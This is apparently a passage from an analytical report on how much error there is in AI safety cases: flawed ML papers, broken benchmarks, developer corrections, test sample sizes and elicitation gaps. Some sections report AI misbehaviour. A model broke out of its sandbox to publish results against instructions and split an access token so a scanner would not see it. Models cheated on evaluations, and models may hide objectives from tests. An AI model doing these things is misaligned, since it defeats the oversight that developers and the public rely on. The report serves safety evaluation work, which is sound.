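AI safety cases rest largely on experiments with AI models, so machine-learning research is a closer comparison than biomedicine. One of the best-known problems in machine-learning research is data leakage, in which a model is trained on information from the test data and so scores better than it would on new data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that machine learning did much better than older statistical methods. Correcting the errors removed this advantage and left those papers' main conclusion unsupported. But Kapoor and Narayanan counted only papers in which someone had already found leakage, so their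 figures don't show how common it is.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate of mistakes in AI papers. The study ran a checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and claims that contradicted the results. A second copy threw out false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive. The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR.

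Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. False alarms raise the published rates and missed errors lower them, so the two effects partly cancel out.

The bigger difficulty is that Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake "substantive" if it might change some of a paper's results, alter how people interpret them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One example is a hundredfold overstatement of a dataset's size, which might not affect the paper's conclusions. Another is a faulty step in a proof, which could well leave the theorem without support. Bianchi and colleagues did not count how many papers had a mistake that overturned the main claim.

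Attempts to rerun experiments give results that look much worse. *PaperDoctor* (2026) used AI agents to rerun experiments from papers that ICML, another leading conference, had selected as among its best. Of 167 planned experiments, 132 ran, and only 19 of those matched the number in the paper. Taken at face value, this would mean that about 86% of the experiments that ran failed to replicate.

That figure is not a sound estimate of P(¬A), because the agents fail too. *RECLAIM* (2026) covers 400 attempts by agents to reproduce machine-learning results. The most common process failure, with 63 cases, was that the agent rewrote the code but never checked the result. *RECLAIM* also found real discrepancies. For seven papers, the settings released with the model differed from those in the paper.

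*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) goes further in separating failed runs from flawed papers. Its agents tried to reproduce 133 results, and 85 failed to run properly. The agents judged that 68 of these failures needed no action from the papers' authors, often because there wasn't enough time or computing power. Three of the 48 successful runs did need action, because the outputs were incomplete or didn't match. In total, the agents thought that 20 of the 133 results, or 15%, had a problem the authors should deal with. This is perhaps the fairest of the replication figures, though it still includes missing files and other faults that don't undermine the finding.

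User complaints give a lower rate. *ReproRepo* (2026) started with 12,686 conference papers and found 1,149 (9%) for which people trying to use the code had reported problems reproducing the work. Most of these papers had only a few reports, while a small number of popular ones had many. As with retractions, the count depends on how many people looked.

None of these checks covers a paper whose experiments are correct but whose conclusion doesn't follow from them. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) argues that peer review in machine learning is not designed to catch this either. Kinne's example is a paper presented at ICLR in 2026 by Anthropic researchers, who found that models' mistakes became less consistent as tasks got harder. They predicted that advanced AI would be more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue a bad goal consistently. Kinne accepts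 the measurements but not the prediction, because the paper's method works only on tasks with a known right answer, and many real situations have none.

Kinne is one critic writing about one paper, and she gives no figures for how often reviewers miss such gaps. But her complaint applies to safety cases like the cyber template, because an error rate for formulas and calculations leaves out the doubtful steps between the test score and the claim about harm.

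### Faults in widely used benchmarks

Developers often measure a model's capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. OpenAI warned in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed evaluations can give a false picture of capabilities and so misrepresent safety cases. The direction of the error matters as much as its size. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, so an inability argument that relies on the test will make the model look safer than it is. A test that accepts wrong answers has the opposite effect.

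SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. A model has to fix a bug in real code, and its fix must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 older problems and removing the bad ones. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI later audited 138 problems in the set that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems reviewed.

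Most of these faults made the benchmark too hard. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code, but its tests failed any solution without a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

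The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where one would expect to find the broken ones. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. If those 82 were impossible, the highest score a model could honestly get would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A developer who planned to treat a model as dangerous once it scored 85% might never have had to, however good its models became.

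OpenAI also found an error that makes models look more capable than they are. The problems and their solutions are public, and every frontier model that it tested could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes for the software. Because the two errors affect the score in opposite directions, nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

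OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public problems as suspicious. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, with five reviewing each problem, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable. Its author told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

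Some faults in SWE-bench Pro make models look stronger. The human engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents' figure was 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

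In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, issued a corrected version of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, the error nearly always makes a model look weaker, because a correct solution gets no credit and a model can match the wrong answer only by making the same mistake or having seen that answer before.

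Benchmarks for alignment can have wrong answers too. HH-RLHF is a dataset of paired AI responses in which people marked the one they thought more helpful or harmless. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs out of 8,552 in its test set and had three AI models judge them. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the three agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. A model that prefers the better answer in a mislabelled pair loses marks, so these errors make it look less aligned than it is. The loosest count is five times the strictest, and every error rate in this area similarly depends on someone deciding what counts as an error.

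A fault in a benchmark matters less if it affects both sides of a comparison. In the cyber template, the developer compares the model's score with an apprentice's. If neither can solve a broken task, the comparison may still be valid. It isn't valid if the fault affects only one side, for instance if the apprentice can ask the organisers what an unclear task means and the model can't.

Errors also spread from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers rarely revisit a benchmark's answers after release, and that people often build new benchmarks from old ones, carrying over their mistakes. Two benchmarks that agree may therefore share the same errors, and a safety case that cites both has less evidence than it seems to.

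Five AI models can now audit 50 complex benchmark tasks for less than $15, according to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026). The researchers found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific tasks that people had already reviewed. Its creators confirmed all 12, some of which had made tasks impossible. Experts still have to check what the AI models report, but a developer has little excuse for basing a safety case on a benchmark it never audited, and a reader should raise P(¬A) when a developer does so.

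### Corrections by developers and evaluators

The most relevant evidence comes from errors in developers' and evaluators' own safety work. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The earlier estimates had overstated those models' abilities, so the error would have made any inability argument that used them more cautious.

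OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that during training it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the absence of such signs becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

Anthropic reported making the same kind of mistake when a technical error let the code that assigns rewards see the chains of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred only in certain kinds of task, such as office work and operating a computer through its screen, but it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, and thinks it may have affected the model's ability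 to keep secrets.

Part of Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview is that earlier Claude models showed no sign of dangerous goals. But the most recent of those models was trained with the same fault as Mythos Preview, so the evidence from both models could be misleading for the same reason. When two companies make similar mistakes, readers also have less reason to treat their safety cases as independent.

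Anthropic also made an error of judgement. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the company admits that when it first deployed the model internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Warning signs had appeared during training, but Anthropic was unsure how they would carry over to real use.

Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview report three days after publishing it. It admitted that its testers had attacked only one component of the monitoring system, and it weakened a claim about the future. Anthropic had originally written that it would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". The corrected version claims an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic had identified in Mythos Preview. This is a much weaker claim, since a developer could make significant improvements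 and still fail to keep the risk low. Anthropic did not change its main conclusion that the overall risk was very low.

We can't calculate an error rate from these corrections, because nobody knows how many errors the companies have found but not disclosed, or how many they haven't found. It would also be unfair to count each correction against the company that made it, since a developer that publishes its mistakes may well be more careful than one that publishes none. But the corrections do show that serious teams make errors in the parts of the work that a safety case depends on, and that some of these errors persist through several models.

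### Safety cases in other industries

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined a small number of real safety cases from industries that have used them for longer than the AI industry, and found fallacious reasoning. Some arguments drew the wrong conclusion from their evidence, and others left out important evidence. They used these findings and a survey of general fallacies to make a list that engineers could check their own arguments against.

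The sample was too small to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that fallacies are common even when professionals write the case. A system may be safe even if its safety case contains a fallacy, and a skipped step may take only a sentence or another test to repair. But a reader who finds a gap should ask whether the developer can fill it, because until then the conclusion is unsupported at that point.

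The standard example of a safety case that failed completely is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led an independent inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the work was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. In his view, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

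Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. An AI developer could make the same mistake if earlier models had caused no trouble, especially when the staff who write the case also want to release the model. The Nimrod case also shows that an independent adviser does not guarantee that anyone will find the flaw. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, because inquiries like this one usually follow a disaster and so miss the bad safety cases of aircraft that never crash.

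### From any error to an error that voids the conclusion

P(¬A) covers only errors that void the conclusion, so it is much lower than the probability of any error at all. The chance of some mistake in a long safety case is close to 100%. To get from there to P(¬A), a reader can split it into two factors:

P(¬A) = P(serious error) × P(conclusion void | serious error)

The chance that a safety case's conclusion fails because of a serious error is the chance that the case contains at least one such error, multiplied by the chance that the conclusion then fails. The best available figure for the first comes from Bianchi and colleagues, who found a potentially substantive mistake in 24 to 36% of AI papers. Nobody has measured the second. If the main conclusion fails in only 5% of papers with such a mistake, the lower figure gives 24% × 5%, or about 1%. If it fails in 33%, the higher figure gives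 36% × 33%, or about 12%.

A defensible starting range for the chance of error in an AI safety case that outsiders haven't checked is therefore roughly 1% to 10%. This range is a judgement, and the gap between one in twenty and one in three is a guess. The lower end matches the top of the range that Cokol and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers under close scrutiny, which is somewhat reassuring, but both figures come from research papers, not safety cases.

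There are good reasons not to start with an estimate below 1%. AI safety cases are new, they often depend on evidence that outsiders can't see, and the people who write them usually work for the company that wants to go ahead. An estimate of one in a thousand might be reasonable for a kind of safety case that had succeeded thousands of times, but no AI developer has such a record.

The upper end of 10% is harder to justify. A benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken does not make 30% of safety cases wrong, so the broken benchmarks don't by themselves show that 10% is too low. Most cases use several kinds of evidence, and a developer is likely to spend much more effort on a safety case than researchers spend on a typical conference paper. The corrections from METR and Anthropic changed figures and wording but not the main conclusions. However, the audits mostly catch errors in what people wrote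 down. They don't cover tests that are correct but too narrow, or abilities that testers failed to bring out, so these need separate estimates on top of the starting value.

Where a case falls within the range depends largely on how much room for error it has. METR's 20% correction would make no difference to a claim that a model's time horizon is a tenth of some danger threshold. An error of the same size in the other direction could overturn a claim that the model is 10% below the threshold. The starting value should be near 1% for the first claim and near 10% or higher for the second, even if the same team produced both with the same care.

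## Finding what the evaluations did not test

The starting range of 1% to 10% allows for mistakes in the work a developer did. But a test without mistakes can still fail to support a claim that covers things nobody tested, a problem called the evaluation gap. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A reviewer therefore has to work out what those tests could have detected.

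### How much a clean result shows

Suppose evaluators give a model n independent trials and it does nothing harmful in any of them. If its true chance of doing harm in each trial is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that still fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is

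p ≈ 3/n

If a model does no harm in n trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its rate of harm. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a limit of about 1%, because a model that did harm 1% of the time would get through all 300 only about one time in twenty. A limit of one in a million needs about three million clean trials, and a model at that limit could still do harm in about a thousand conversations out of a billion.

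A one in twenty chance of being misled by luck may already be more doubt than the safety case allows. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 6.9/n after n trials without a failure, so supporting the same claim takes more than twice as many trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight widely used sets of test prompts. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. For a test of AdvBench's size, Kaur's figures are:

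| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Prompts needed to get that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur wrote the paper partly to defend benchmarks against critics who call them worthless, and the top row supports that defence. Suppose a reader thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the reader should put only about 7% on the higher rate. If the two candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is hardly any evidence, lowering the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. At still lower rates, a single harmful answer is much stronger evidence than a run of clean answers.

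Kaur proves that when a harm is rare enough, no benchmark of practical size is large enough to test for it. The paper takes 100,000 independent prompts as the practical maximum. For any rate p below about one in 72,000, a clean result on that many prompts, with no harm observed, cannot even halve the odds that the harm rate is p rather than p/2. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, but it lets a developer work out before running a test whether a clean result could support the claim.

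Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in a thousand. However, the developer has to know the campaign's success rate against dangerous models, which means trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report this rate. A hundred messages from an expert also count as only one trial if each builds on the last answer.

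Fixed prompts are often not independent either, because authors write many of them from the same few templates. If a benchmark has 25 prompts per template and answers within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, it provides about as much information as 29% as many independent prompts. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that would raise the limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Developers sometimes leave it unclear what they counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate of harmful answers, which is the rate that matters to users.

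### Comparing the tests with real use

The 3/n limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Let u be the share of real use that the tests did not represent. With no other information, the harm rate in real use could be as high as

(1 − u) × 3/n + u

The second term assumes that the model fails every time in the situations the tests left out. If those situations make up 2% of real use, 300 trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, and three million support a limit of about 2%, because more trials of the same kind shrink only the first term. The assumption is usually too pessimistic, but a developer who wants a lower limit has to give an argument about the untested situations.

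Kaur tried to measure the mismatch by comparing the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 messages people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble what attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against, and thought that building one was more urgent than making benchmarks bigger.

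A reviewer can look for untested conditions by listing the conditions the claim covers next to those the evaluations tested: who is using the model, what they want, which tools the model has, how long it works and how many copies work together. Wherever the two lists differ, the developer should explain why the difference doesn't matter. Published reports may not even give the number of trials. In a preliminary look at nine of them, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

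### Tasks that stand in for the harm

A test that stands in for the harm, such as the capture-the-flag exercises in the cyber template, may measure something else. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the benchmarks it examined scored safety only as pass or fail, which ignores how severe a failure is. Halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

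CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, separates tests of what a model can output from tests of what happens when people use it. A model may be able to state a dangerous fact that would not help a criminal. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with conventional tools.

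The gap can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that tests of biological knowledge miss the physical difficulties of making a weapon. Epoch did not think the tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make one, but it considered Anthropic largely justified in tightening its precautions anyway. This error is on the safe side for an inability argument. A reviewer should worry more about a test that is harder than the real task, or that leaves out an easier way to do the same harm.

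Refusal rates are also a poor substitute because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but would give no help to someone in a crisis. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, and having specialists decide what a good answer would be.

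Evaluators often test a model's alignment by asking it what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) contrast a typical question with the situation it describes. In the question, the developer will replace the model tomorrow, and the model has access to the company's files and could secretly copy itself. The model is asked whether it would. An agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act) would instead have to work out from a mass of chat messages, emails and documents that a replacement was coming, and could then do far more than answer yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that whether the answers predict the behaviour remains an open question, but a safety case that relies on such answers has to show that they do.

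Efforts to make testing safer can also widen the gap. Ryan reports that, after its models caused incidents during tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. The precaution was sensible, but a reviewer can learn little from a clean result in an offline test about a model that customers will use online.

### Long conversations and many agents

An Anthropic paper sums up a safety evaluation as the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" But a patient user can keep each input harmless. The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question sounds innocent, but the answers together make a guide to a romance scam.

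A longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a harmful answer, even if the user isn't clever. If each answer had an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 40 answers would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one. A user who learns from each refusal would presumably get a harmful answer more often. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user, replying to whatever the tested model says, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is much closer to real misuse than a list of questions, but the result still depends on how persistent and inventive the simulated user is, and on whether the grader detects the harm. Automated graders may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, so Anthropic also recommends checking them against human experts.

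Attackers can also divide the work by giving several AI agents separate tasks. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) reports that one operation against roughly 50 organisations did this and carried stolen passwords over from one session to the next. An evaluator who tested each request separately might well have found nothing wrong with any of them. Anthropic now offers business customers monitoring for patterns across requests, which helps to catch such attacks but doesn't make the earlier single-request tests any more informative.

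Agents may also cause harm together without a human attacker. OpenAI tests whether an agent will carry out unauthorised requests from another agent, but a group of agents could do harm without any of them making such a request. Each trial of a claim about a thousand agents working together requires running a thousand agents, and 300 such trials may be too expensive.

### Changes after release

Even a test that matched real use at release can go out of date. A safety case can allow for better prompts and software, but the people using the model also change. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that in late 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign by suspected state-sponsored attackers, who had used Claude for most of the work. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns. A safety case that considered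 only attacks by states would not have covered the later campaigns.

Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude assess the safety of each conversation straight after replying. Since June 2026, these assessments have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The lack of alerts from those methods was therefore not evidence that the misuse wasn't happening.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. They involved a model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited group of its own staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

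In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The experiment was a public contest whose instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox was supposed to keep it off the public internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its result. An evaluator who stopped the test after half an hour would have recorded no escape.

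In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it because it was using an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get round the scanner. A monitor that checked one action at a time might have accepted each step.

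OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, trained it to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, and after several weeks of renewed use it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

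This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problems it had found, but weaker evidence about problems it hadn't, because the replay used the same situations that had led to the new safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the quiet weeks contained, so readers can't apply the rule of three to them. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must combine testing with limited release, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model. This strategy works if the first failures are small enough to survive. The first failure here was harmless, but it could not be undone because other contestants copied the published result before OpenAI could take it down.

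### A measurement without an upper limit

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do. METR had trouble setting one when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

None of these choices is clearly right. Evaluators who count a run with cheating as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of at least 24, far more than the 20% correction that METR made in March.

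Suppose a developer claimed that a model was safe because its time horizon was under 100 hours. Two of METR's figures would support the claim and the third would contradict it. A cautious reviewer would use the highest, "more than 270 hours", but that figure sets no upper limit, so it can't support a claim that the horizon is below any longer time. The measurement is still useful, though much more for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe, since even the lowest figure means the model can often finish tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day.

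### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection to some alignment claims. Several laws and guidelines call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper argues that behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

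In Kaur's terms, a test that both kinds of model pass equally often has no power to tell them apart. A clean result is equally likely from either, so it should not change a reader's odds, however many trials the developer runs. This applies fully only to a model that conceals its objective perfectly. A model that occasionally slips up would produce different results over enough trials, which is why Anthropic relies so heavily on the claim that its models are bad at keeping secrets.

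Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference between the access a rule assumes and the access an independent checker can get. They rank access in five levels, from seeing only a model's outputs, through reading the developer's documents, to inspecting the model's internal workings and beyond. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and among their seven main examples, Singapore's testing scheme came closest to asking only for what checkers could verify. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, got their worst rating because checking its claims about catastrophic risk requires access that independent checkers don't have.

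The two writers admit that these ratings involve judgement, and they had compared only four of the 21 entries with the original legal text. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias, and for showing that a model has some ability. They object to using these tests to show that something is absent. They would change their minds if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

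### Relying on several kinds of evidence

Developers reply that they don't rely on a single test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests, observation of models during training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It argues that these methods together provide stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists eight main claims in its argument about misalignment, including claims about covert abilities, experience with earlier models and safeguards against harm.

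This reply deals with much of the problem. The searching agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When they find something the fixed tests missed, OpenAI writes a new test for it. The fixed tests also seem to predict behavior in production to some extent, because in one study the models that scored better generally behaved better there too.

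Observing real use largely removes the mismatch between test and use, and it can provide millions of trials. But a conversation counts as clean only if the monitor would have noticed a problem. If the monitor catches a share d of harmful conversations, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

In Zhang and colleagues' work, self-assessments on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. If d, the share of harmful conversations detected, is 78%, a million conversations with none flagged would support a limit of about 3.8 in a million instead of 3. The true d may be lower, since the stronger classifier presumably misses some harm too. For a kind of misuse that the monitor doesn't detect, d is close to zero and the conversations set almost no limit. OpenAI adds that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that its own researchers'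 work may not resemble other people's, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

Several sources of evidence help most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If one cause, such as a model recognising tests, defeats all three in 5% of cases, all three miss it at least 5% of the time. Seth and Sankarapu's objection is strongest here, because fixed tests, monitoring and searching agents all mainly study a model's behaviour. Records of behaviour can't reveal an objective that the model never acts on when someone could notice.

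Using several kinds of evidence also doesn't prove that the list of dangers is complete. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the important ways a model could do harm. Tests can refute that claim by revealing a danger nobody had listed, but finding no problems when testing for the listed dangers is no evidence for it. A reviewer has to judge it separately, by trying to think of dangers the developer left out.

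## Allowing for capabilities that testing failed to bring out

A developer can test for the right danger and still underestimate the model's ability. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, by prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or more computing time. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability the model has or that someone could give it with few resources.

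Underestimating a model weakens any safety case, but an inability argument depends entirely on the measurement. One success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with that prompt, those tools and that budget. If an attacker can find a setup that works, the claim that the model lacks the ability is false, even if every score in the safety case is correct.

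The cyber claim that Barrett and colleagues examined must also hold "even absent safeguards". A model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as coding agents.

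### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the ways of improving a finished model into five groups:

- teaching it to use tools, such as a web browser
- changing the prompt, for instance by including solved examples
- adding a scaffold, which is software that structures the model's reasoning and passes information between copies of it
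- generating many answers and choosing the best
- fine-tuning it on better data

To compare these, they asked how much more computing a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement. If a model with a new tool performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times as much computing, the tool has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cited an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a frontier model.

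Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in each one. Many of the gains also applied to only one kind of task. Evaluators now use most of these techniques routinely, so the 2023 figures don't show how much a test misses today. Measuring that requires comparing setups that a competent evaluator might choose.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another divided the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before starting. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points. That figure leaves out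 runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simple loop also had slightly different tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder tasks, so evaluators can't assume that the gap will close as models improve. Starace also cites an earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

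The gap is sometimes smaller. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models, to see whether its scaffolds understated what the models could do. It resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. METR's versions of the two products still had minor flaws, and its researcher thought small changes might make the agents moderately better.

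These results may be consistent if the first few improvements to a scaffold matter most. *Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesizes that basic tools and files bring a steep early gain, followed by a plateau. It also cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues that measured the parts of a scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools added 3.3, and software between the model and its tools added 2.2, while changing the system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. An evaluator who had tried changing only the system prompt might have wrongly concluded that no further gain was possible.

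### Computing time

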